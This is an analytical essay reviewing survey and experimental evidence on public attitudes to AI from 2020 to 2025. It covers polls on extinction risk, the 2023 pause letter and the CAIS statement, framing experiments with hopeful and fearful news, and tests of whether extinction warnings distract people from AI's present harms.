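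The difference is larger than the gap between Bingaman's two frames, but the evidence that news caused it is weaker. People chose whether to follow technology news, and those who did may have become more favorable to AI for other reasons. Brewer and colleagues adjusted for many of these, including education, party and deference to scientists, but could not adjust for all of them. They also asked only about technology news in general, not which stories about AI people had read.

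Watching science fiction did not predict any overall change in support, perhaps because the genre shows both helpful and murderous machines. But among people who regularly followed technology news, the predicted score was 2.89 for those who often watched science fiction and 2.30 for those who seldom did. Among frequent viewers, the predicted score was lower for those who regularly talked about technology (1.77) than for those who didn't (2.65). Brewer and colleagues suspect that menacing films give people more to talk about. These gaps are large because they compare people at the extremes. Adding all the interactions between news, films and conversation explained less than 1% more of the variation in later support.

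### Australians who changed their answers

In *Australian public understandings of artificial intelligence*, Selwyn and Gallo Cordoba (2022) analysed a survey of 2,019 adults and found that many were willing to reassess their views of AI during the survey, after receiving more information and thinking about AI's place in society. The pattern was similar across political orientation, income and social class.

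The survey in *AI for social good?* (Gallo Cordoba, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) had 73 items and ran on an online panel in April 2020. Some items dealt with privacy, fairness and other challenges, and one section covered the use of AI for social and humanitarian ends. This gave respondents much more to think about than a single sentence would, which may be why many of them reconsidered. But without a control group, we can't tell whether the information or the thinking changed their minds, or whether some of the answers were non-attitudes that would have changed anyway.

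The shifts also complicate a comparison between countries. Monash University's *Aussies supportive, but sketchy, about role of AI in society* compared the 63% of Australians who supported developing AI with the 41% of Americans who did in Zhang and Dafoe's survey. But the Australian Computer Society's *What Australians really think of AI* describes 63.5% as the level of support after people had taken the survey. The Americans had answered after a short definition and five examples. Some of the 22-point gap may therefore come from the long questionnaire the Australians had just completed.

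## 2023: extinction warnings and how question wording changed the answers

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people who knew AI mainly from films and news reports could soon try it themselves. Two public warnings followed in the spring of 2023. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100* (2023) covered the letter in *Fortune* on 29 March, and by 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

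The second warning was a single sentence, announced on 30 May in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its signatories held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like work against pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", according to Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, for the Australian broadcaster ABC.

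In Entman's terms, the letter was the fuller frame because it blamed a race between laboratories and proposed a remedy, though it left the danger vague. The May statement specified the danger but gave no cause, which probably made it easier for the heads of AI companies to sign. Musk and Hawking had given similar warnings in 2014, but this time the people building the technology gave them too, and pollsters quickly began asking the public whether it agreed.

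### Concern, worry, likelihood and rank

On 3 April YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. Eleven days later the think tank Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults on related questions, and the results reported in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) looked very different.

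| Question | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI could end the human race | YouGov | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Worry about AI's negative effects in daily life | Rethink Priorities | 72% little or not at all |
| Likelihood of extinction from AI within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% moderately likely or more |
| Likelihood of extinction from AI within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% moderately likely or more |
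| Likeliest cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% chose AI |

The two pollsters' samples differed, but probably not by enough to explain this, and their questions differed more. Both pollsters used people who had volunteered for online surveys and adjusted the answers to match the population. Rethink Priorities did so by estimating how answers varied with age, education, party and other traits, then predicting how a public with the true mix of those traits would answer. It also dropped anyone who failed either of two attention checks.

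Elsey and Moss point out that respondents could have taken "concerned" to refer to how likely the outcome was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt about it, or some mixture. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can sincerely say they are very concerned, because it would mean everyone's death.

YouGov had some doubts about its first result because the extinction question had followed one on AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks". Between 7 and 11 April it polled 1,000 adult citizens without those two questions before it. This version listed AI among nine threats and let people answer that it could not possibly end humanity. The result was again 46%, with 10% choosing "impossible", so the earlier questions had evidently not produced the first figure.

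AI ranked fifth among the nine threats listed, with 46% concerned that it could end humanity. It came behind nuclear weapons (66%), world war (66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion. One in ten were concerned about all nine threats, and they may have been anxious or answering carelessly. Excluding them leaves 36 of every 90 respondents, or 40%, concerned about AI, so careless answers can't account for most of the 46%.

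Naming a threat seems to have raised concern by itself. Before listing any causes, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. More were concerned about extinction from AI (46%) or nuclear weapons (66%), although the general question covers both. YouGov describes this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Zaller and Feldman would also predict this result, since a named cause brings to mind a reason for concern that the general question does not.

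Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about any negative effect of AI on them or on society. The question covered lost jobs and misinformation as well as extinction, yet 72% worried little or not at all, and only 28% worried a fair amount or more. People can therefore express concern when a pollster names a danger but give it little thought otherwise. Elsey and Moss had no comparable figure for crime or rent, so it isn't clear how low 28% is compared with other worries. They also found that worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do net harm than with expecting extinction, perhaps because a lost job is easier to imagine.

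The questions about likelihood differed mainly in their deadlines. In YouGov's second poll, which gave no date, 44% called it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity. Rethink Priorities got 22% for the next 50 years and 9% for the next ten. Its respondents could also choose "slightly likely", which may have attracted people who would have picked YouGov's "somewhat likely". Some may also have hidden their real view for fear of sounding unhinged, so Elsey and Moss asked what share of the population would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who did, which might reflect some hiding or just inaccurate guesses.

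Of these measures, ranking makes concern about AI look smallest because each person gets only one choice. While 42% chose nuclear war, 4% chose AI, the lowest share for any named threat. The next lowest was 8%, for a pandemic. A respondent who thought AI almost as dangerous as nuclear war would have chosen nuclear war and not been counted in AI's 4%. In a separate study, Rethink Priorities concluded that AI risk was not a wholly niche issue, but that it concerned the public much less than nuclear weapons or climate change.

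These results don't necessarily conflict. The same person could be concerned that AI will end humanity in a century or two, yet rarely think about it and fear nuclear war more.

Wording can also affect how optimistic people appear, as a comparison with Monmouth University's January 2023 poll suggests. Elsey and Moss cite Monmouth's finding that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, 41% more harm than good, and 46% equal amounts, close to its 2015 results. In their own poll, 48% expected more good, 31% expected more harm, and 19% were neutral. Their question offered finer grades of good and harm, which could have drawn people with a slight leaning out of the middle, but that doesn't explain why the share expecting more harm was ten points lower. Elsey and Moss suspect that Monmouth's description of AI as computers that can think for themselves contributed, because it may bring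 to mind something more hostile than a chatbot. The samples and interview methods also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap was due to that phrase.

### Did the pause question lead people?

In its first poll, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, quoted their fear of "profound risks", and asked for a view on a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In response, 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it. The question was one-sided, because it told respondents that many experts favoured a pause, and why, but included nothing from opponents. The leaders' support may sway people with no view of their own much as a political party's endorsement would.

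YouGov tested the objection in its second poll by randomly giving people one of three versions of the question. The first had no arguments, the second repeated the original wording, and the third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that had large economic and social benefits. Rethink Priorities then wrote its own version, in which "some" technology leaders had signed and others disagreed. The last column below leaves out people who were neutral or unsure.

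| Poll and wording | Support | Oppose | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April: original | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: original | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: with critics | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: no arguments | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April: leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% | 67% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least for the versions it tested, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. With about 330 people per version, the margin of error on a difference between two of them is more than 7 points. The original wording scored 4 points higher than the plain one, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 11 points. Everyone had also just answered a series of questions about the end of humanity, including some about AI. As in Zhang and Dafoe's arms-race experiment,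 the comparison group had therefore already been exposed to some of the framing being tested.

Support fell from 69% to 61% between two polls in the table that used the same wording a week apart. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since its margin of error is about 5 points. YouGov notes that it ran the first poll shortly after the letter appeared, and support may have been weakening as the news aged. The preceding questions also differed, and the second poll excluded non-citizens.

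Rethink Priorities' result is a tougher test of the defence, which partly holds up. Support was 9 points lower than in YouGov's version with critics. Elsey and Moss attribute the difference to their more neutral framing. They may be right, but they also changed the sample and added a neutral option, which 20% chose. The neutral option alone doesn't explain the difference, because it should have drawn people from both sides, yet opposition rose. Still, supporters outnumbered opponents two to one when the question presented both sides' views, and they outnumbered opponents in every demographic group that Elsey and Moss examined. There was probably a real majority in favour, which the original wording made look larger.

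The answer options in a poll can affect the results more than the arguments it presents. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects some 28 polls. In one, conducted by YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 12% wanted to speed it up. In another, the research company Public First also let people say that development should continue at about the same pace, and 39% chose that option, while 33% chose slower and 11% faster. Americans preferred slower to faster in both polls, but only the first would lead a reader to think that most of them wanted the pace to change.

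### Who agreed with the extinction statement

On 2 and 3 June, a few days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on AI extinction risk, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 American adults. 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When asked whether they supported it, 58% said they did and 22% opposed it. In July, a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute found 70% agreement, while a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates found about 40%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares these figures with responses from the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that advanced AI would kill everyone. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 93% agreed with the statement beforehand and 96% afterward. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no control group, so these results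 are weak evidence of how other people would respond to the statement.

Respondents could agree with the statement without giving anything up, just as they could agree that AI needs careful management. AI Impacts also found that under 1% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue in 2023. Rethink Priorities warned that people who endorse the statement may not support policies that actually treat AI as seriously as pandemics, and that others might support such policies while rejecting the comparison.

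In the same June poll, Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average was 26%, but a minority with very high numbers had pulled it up. The most common answer was around 1%, half the public answered below 15%, and 13% said zero. The median is also unreliable. AI Impacts mentions another survey in which the median for 2100 was 1%, and argues that true attitudes, "insofar as they exist", must be well below 15% because people rate several other threats as greater. That argument seems right to me only for people who think in percentages, and much of the public probably doesn't.

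### Why some people disagreed

Rethink Priorities surveyed a new sample of 1,101 people, asking whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and why. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed by theme, with some counted under more than one.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | In a respondent's words |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
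| AI will not cause extinction | 23% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| Humans will control AI | 9% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI brings benefits | 9% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

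The researchers did not formally sort the comments from people who agreed, most of which repeated that AI was risky and should be taken seriously. The study therefore covers the objections reasonably well but almost none of the reasons for agreement.

The most common objection arose partly from the sentence's wording, which led many respondents to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some read the sentence as a claim that the three dangers were equal, though it can also mean that AI belongs somewhere on the same list. People who objected for that reason may be quite willing to regulate AI. Explicit disbelief in extinction was rarer than the disagreement figure suggests. About 80 people expressed it, or 23% of the 342 and 7% of everyone surveyed. The true share is surely higher, because the researchers counted only those who said so in their comment.

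In YouGov's second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those 65 and over. Yet in the June poll, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to reject the extinction statement. The comments may also explain this difference. Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half said other priorities mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half, and climate change came up often. Young people were more concerned about extinction in general (62% against 29%), so they may have had more threats to rank above AI. The researchers found the age difference while exploring the data and wanted a larger study to confirm it.

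Many who thought AI was "not yet" a threat saw that as enough reason to ignore it for now. One had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years later "here we are". Others believed that a program can do only what its programmers tell it to. Rethink Priorities considers this a misunderstanding that better information might correct.

But it might not change their minds. Rethink Priorities cautions that stated reasons can be rationalisations, made up after the answer. A person who dislikes alarm may say no at once and only then think of climate change. And someone with three objections may drop one and still disagree. To find out whether the comparison with nuclear war puts people off, researchers would have to show the sentence with it to one randomly assigned group and without it to another. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) goes further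 than this evidence allows in arguing that messages about existential risk won't build a public movement for AI safety. The 2023 polls show wide agreement with the warning but little everyday worry, and they don't show that another message would have done better.

### Worry before and after the statement

Rethink Priorities asked about everyday worry in both of its polls, one in April, before the May statement, and one in June, after it. In April, 27% said they did not worry at all and 21% said they worried a fair amount. In June, each figure was 24%. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent about 52% of the time, where 50% means no difference. The effect size is about 0.07, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

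Daily worry therefore barely changed, despite seven weeks of heavy coverage and a warning from the heads of the leading AI companies. This is only a weak test of the extinction frame, because the June poll came three days after the statement and many respondents may not have heard of it. The pause letter was already weeks old in April, so any effect it had would be in both figures. Concern about extinction didn't rise over the rest of the year either, and YouGov found it at 43% in November. By 2025, however, everyday worry was modestly higher than in 2023, according to Rethink Priorities (2025).

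## 2024 and 2025: experiments with hopeful, apocalyptic and present-harm news

Everyday worry about AI barely changed during the warnings of spring 2023, but polls could not isolate their effect because people were also hearing about ChatGPT, lost jobs and new medical tools. In 2024 two research teams ran experiments with texts much closer to real news than the single sentences used in 2020. A team at Georgia State University compared a hopeful article with a fearful one. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich used headlines to test the common complaint that extinction warnings make people care less about the harm AI already does.

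### A hopeful article and a fearful one

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024 for *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (*Science Communication*, 2025). The respondents came from an opt-in panel and matched census figures for age, gender, education, region and race. All first read a short definition of AI as the ability of computers to learn and act like humans.

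The control group read nothing else. A second group read a 426-word mock news article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", about more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, facial recognition that improves public safety, and lessons tailored to each student. A third group read a fearful article of about the same length on the same subjects. It described serious errors, unfeeling robots, surveillance, and students who might never learn to write and might spend more time with devices than with teachers. Most of these harms are near-term, so the article was closer to a present-harm frame than to an extinction frame.

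Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives each article's effect compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Hopeful article | Fearful article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact will be positive (average of five questions) | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for further development | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no significant effect | +0.21 |
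| Trust in science to solve problems | no significant effect | −0.22 |
| Scientists should understand all problems before releasing more AI | no significant effect | +0.31 |

The second and third rows are identical for both articles, including the significance tests. This looks more like a copying error than a coincidence, so one of the rows may be wrong. The two results should still be similar, because people who think the benefits outweigh the risks presumably tend to support development.

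Palm and colleagues expected the hopeful article to reduce demand for regulation, but it did not. Someone can look forward to better diagnoses and still want the government to check the software. The effect of hopeful messages may depend on the subject, since Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* that positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation.

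The drop in trust in science is harder to interpret. Participants were asked whether science lets us overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. Readers of the fearful article had just read several examples of a technology creating new problems, so they may have been answering about AI. The question can't show a lasting loss of trust in vaccines or climate research, which would be a much bigger finding.

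### How large the effects were

The effects in the table are in scale points, but the published significance test allows a rough conversion into effect sizes. For the hopeful article's effect on support, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the article did nothing) was 0.002. That corresponds to an estimate about 3.1 times its standard error, which is roughly half the 95% margin of error. The standard error was therefore about 0.08 points. With 829 people in the hopeful group and 1,330 in the control group, answers must have had a spread of about 1.75 points, which gives:

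hopeful article: 0.24 / 1.75 ≈ 0.14

fearful article: 0.67 / 1.75 ≈ 0.38

gap between the two: 0.91 / 1.75 ≈ 0.52

These figures are right only if the support row is correct. If it is, the gap between the articles was more than twice the 0.2 that Bingaman and colleagues found between two one-sentence frames. By the same method, the fearful article's effect on views about regulation was only about 0.12. Most Americans already wanted AI to be carefully managed, which left less room for a frame to increase that demand.

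Palm and colleagues attribute their larger effects to the length and detail of the articles. This fits Chong and Druckman's model of an attitude as a sum of weighted considerations. The statement that AI "brings many dangers" adds one vague consideration that most people already have, while an article can add half a dozen specific ones. Some of these, such as what AI could do to a child's writing, may be new to some readers.

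The choice of questions probably contributed to the effects too. The largest effects were on beliefs about jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, which the articles covered. Respondents could answer most of those questions by repeating what they had just read. Support for AI development, on which they had to draw their own conclusion, changed less.

Because each article combined many arguments, the experiment can't show which ones worked. Later experiments began to address this by testing single harms. Nobody read both articles, and everyone answered right away, conditions in which framing effects are usually largest. Palm and colleagues call for tests in which people see both sides and know who is speaking. They also cite Belgian experiments on government use of AI, in which people's existing attitudes toward government, privacy and AI mattered more than the information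 they received.

### The readers who left the sample

The comparison with the control group has a more technical problem. Palm and colleagues ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page. Finishing the article in that time would require reading more than 800 words a minute, so the rule removed only people who could not have read it properly. But the control group had no article, so people who would have skipped one stayed in. An attention check removed some careless respondents from all three groups, though probably not all of them.

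The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group, 829 in the hopeful group and 877 in the fearful group. If the groups started out equal in size, the study lost over a third of the people assigned to read an article, and those who remained may differ from the control group despite random assignment.

Suppose a third of the control group would have skipped an article if given one, and these people rate AI 0.6 points higher than the rest. They would raise the control group's average by 0.2 points. Compared with only the careful readers in the control group, the effects on beliefs about AI's impact would be +0.60 for hopeful news and −0.60 for apocalyptic news, rather than +0.40 and −0.80, so the two would be equally strong. If the skippers rated AI 0.6 points lower than the rest, the true effects would be +0.20 and −1.00, and apocalyptic news would exceed hopeful news in strength by 0.80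 points rather than 0.40.

The comparison with the control group would have been fairer if that group had read an article of the same length on an unrelated topic, such as gardening, and the 30-second rule had applied to everyone. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the rule applied to both groups. Those groups ended up 1.2 points apart in their beliefs about AI's impact, on a scale that spans six points.

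### Fear and hope compared

Taken at face value, the fearful article changed beliefs twice as much as the hopeful one and changed support for development nearly three times as much. The two effects on support differ in size by 0.43 points, with a margin of error of about 0.25, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

One possible reason is that bad news generally affects people more than good news of the same size. Another is that American coverage of AI had been mostly hopeful for years, so the promise of better medicine may have been familiar, while fewer people had heard about the harm to schools. Palm and colleagues also cite an experiment by Choi in which people saw AI's effects as either near or distant. Seeing them as near increased the risks people perceived but not the benefits, which also favors bad news.

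The fearful article could also have been better written. The experiment used only one article of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of that particular text. Researchers could separate them by writing ten articles of each kind and showing each reader one at random. The one-sentence frames of 2020 showed no such asymmetry, as each moved average support 0.09 points from the control group's. It is reasonable to think that fearful messages about AI are more persuasive than hopeful ones, but the evidence that they are twice as persuasive is weak.

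### The distraction hypothesis

Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and misinformation believe that warnings about human extinction from AI compete with their own for public attention. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) raised an early objection of this kind the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement. It argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic, a war involving a nuclear power and climate change were already under way. It also argued that if the signatories really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once.

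In June 2023 Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Nature's editors also objected that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told Nature that the industry's letters were limiting who counted as an expert.

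The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that AI's present harms deserve more attention than the possibility of human extinction. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They said AI companies publish poor research that misdirects regulators toward imaginary scenarios, and they called the companies' voluntary promises to President Biden in the summer of 2023 toothless.

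Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned these complaints into an argument with two premises.

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, helps executives who favour self-regulation to dominate the debate, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI causes today.

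The four effects in the first premise concern money, companies and politicians, not what ordinary people think. For the argument to work through public opinion, extinction warnings must make people more concerned about extinction, this concern must displace some of their concern about present harms, and politicians must then feel less pressure to act on those harms. An experiment can test the first two steps.

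The usual reason given for the second step is that attention is limited. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023 that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people copy one another in deciding what to attend to. That is plausible, but limited attention doesn't determine which subject gets less of it. Someone who reads about AI extinction may spend less time thinking about football but just as much time thinking about facial recognition.

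### Arguments against it

In July 2023, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied to the journal's editorial in *Nature and the Machines*. Price replied again on his own in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Its title is his slogan for the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the human species. People who want to set the danger aside therefore need to be extremely sure, and he saw no sign that the editors had the expertise to be that certain.

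The rule is a good reason to take extinction seriously even when its odds are low, but it doesn't show that doing so takes no resources from other problems, and Price accepts that time and money are finite. He answers the complaint about distraction separately, arguing that it would be wasteful to treat the two kinds of risk apart because regulators have to deal with both and decisions made now will limit later choices. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 article for *Time*, similarly argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

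Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence of each of the four effects. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. But most of its evidence is public record, so readers can judge it.

ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the fear and the rise in generative AI investment, which reached $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 level. Executives were prominent in the debate, as they are in many industries. Tobacco and energy companies had used their prominence to play down risks, so it would be odd for AI companies to try to escape regulation by warning that their product might be lethal.

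Critics suspect companies of steering discussion toward the future, especially in private meetings with officials. But a company worried about its brand has to respond to present harms. In 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased output from the company's image generator unacceptable, and Google took the feature offline. This one example does not show how companies behave in private meetings.

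The record on legislation is stronger evidence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The extinction frame evidently hadn't kept present harms off the agenda in either place. Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 did concentrate on extreme risks, but Swoboda and colleagues think that is natural at an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution.

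### Testing the hypothesis with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether news about AI causing human extinction changes what people think about its present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific, an opt-in platform, and no one took part in more than one. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

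Hoes and Gilardi showed each treated group five headlines with opening lines, about either extinction, present harms or benefits. A control group saw no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in writing.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures. For capability, they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. For likelihood, they judged whether it would happen within ten years, and for impact, how significant it would be if it did. The first study measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second study and used all three measures in the last.

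The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. With that many, three or four could pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. The table shows the effects of the extinction headlines.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
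| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
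| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The evidence supports the first step of the hypothesis fairly well. Reading five headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation of the answers was about one point, the effect size was roughly 0.25.

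The results give much less support to the second step. Seven of the ten rows are about present harms, and in six of them the effect was positive. In the first study, people who had read only about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. Perhaps reading that AI could end humanity makes people think it more capable of harm in general, including biased hiring decisions. Respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey similarly seemed to apply one general level of concern to every problem they rated.

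Hoes and Gilardi's article shows the ratings of people who saw the hopeful headlines only in a chart, and the effects given in its text are all for the extinction headlines. It therefore doesn't provide a second test of whether fear persuades more than hope, and the two-to-one advantage of fear still rests on Palm and colleagues' pair of articles.

### The result that pointed toward distraction

In the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The distraction hypothesis predicts this drop, since a biased loan decision could easily seem less important next to the end of humanity.

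The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. That is a poor reason to dismiss the result, since 0.049 would have been almost equally strong evidence. A better reason is that the same comparison gave +0.11 in the third study. The published p-value for that estimate implies a plausible range of about −0.18 to +0.40, which includes a slight drop but not one of 0.42.

The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Their simple average is about −0.16, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so a small amount of distraction remains possible. Half of the second study's participants were British, while all of the third's were American. In the first two studies, participants rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of outcome, and in the third they rated all of them. If distraction occurs only in Britain, or only for certain harms, the third study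 could have missed it, but the published results don't favour either explanation over chance.

The impact question was also a crude measure. On average, participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, but few people can think human extinction would matter about as much as misinformation. More likely, participants gave a high number to anything that sounded bad, and the average of such answers would barely move if their priorities changed modestly.

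### Belief and attention

Hoes and Gilardi concluded that people are much more concerned about present harms than about existential risks. Their participants rated present harms as considerably more likely, and as something AI was more capable of causing. But these ratings measure beliefs about the world, not worry or salience. A person may remain just as confident that AI discriminates while gradually ceasing to think about it.

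The word "distraction" refers to that kind of loss. It would appear most clearly in questions that force people to choose, such as which danger the government should deal with first. The earlier studies included rankings of the risks, a petition for responsible AI development, and questions on policy and other social problems. But the article's main results cover only capability, likelihood and impact, and its final study dropped everything else. An experiment that ended within minutes also could not show how reading about extinction every week for a year affects people.

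Hoes was appropriately cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. In response to the results, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, publicly conceded that he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion from the effect on the campaigners who influence policy, and thought the worry about campaigners had also proved unfounded, because the two camps had often helped each other.

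### Journalists, funders and lawmakers

Critics can accept all the findings of the Zurich experiments and keep most of their argument, because issues compete much more directly for a newspaper's front page or a legislature's limited sitting days than for a reader's concern. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, complained in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first shifts money and legislative attention. That could be true even if public opinion had not changed.

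The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats as unsettled whether apocalyptic warnings about AI distract from its present harms. It takes Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but does not settle whether the warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' time. As support for the distraction claim, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI obscure documented harms.

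In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who heads journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, directs the accusation at politicians and journalists. Kayser-Bril notes that American government documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. Kayser-Bril infers that the companies used the fear to escape binding law.

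The sequence of events fits that story, but it also fits a simpler one, that von der Leyen was responding to a warning from eminent scientists months after a startling new product appeared. Kayser-Bril concedes that the companies are less likely to have secretly agreed on the message than to have each seen that it worked. Showing that the message did work would require evidence that officials had planned stricter rules on present harms and dropped them because of talk about extinction.

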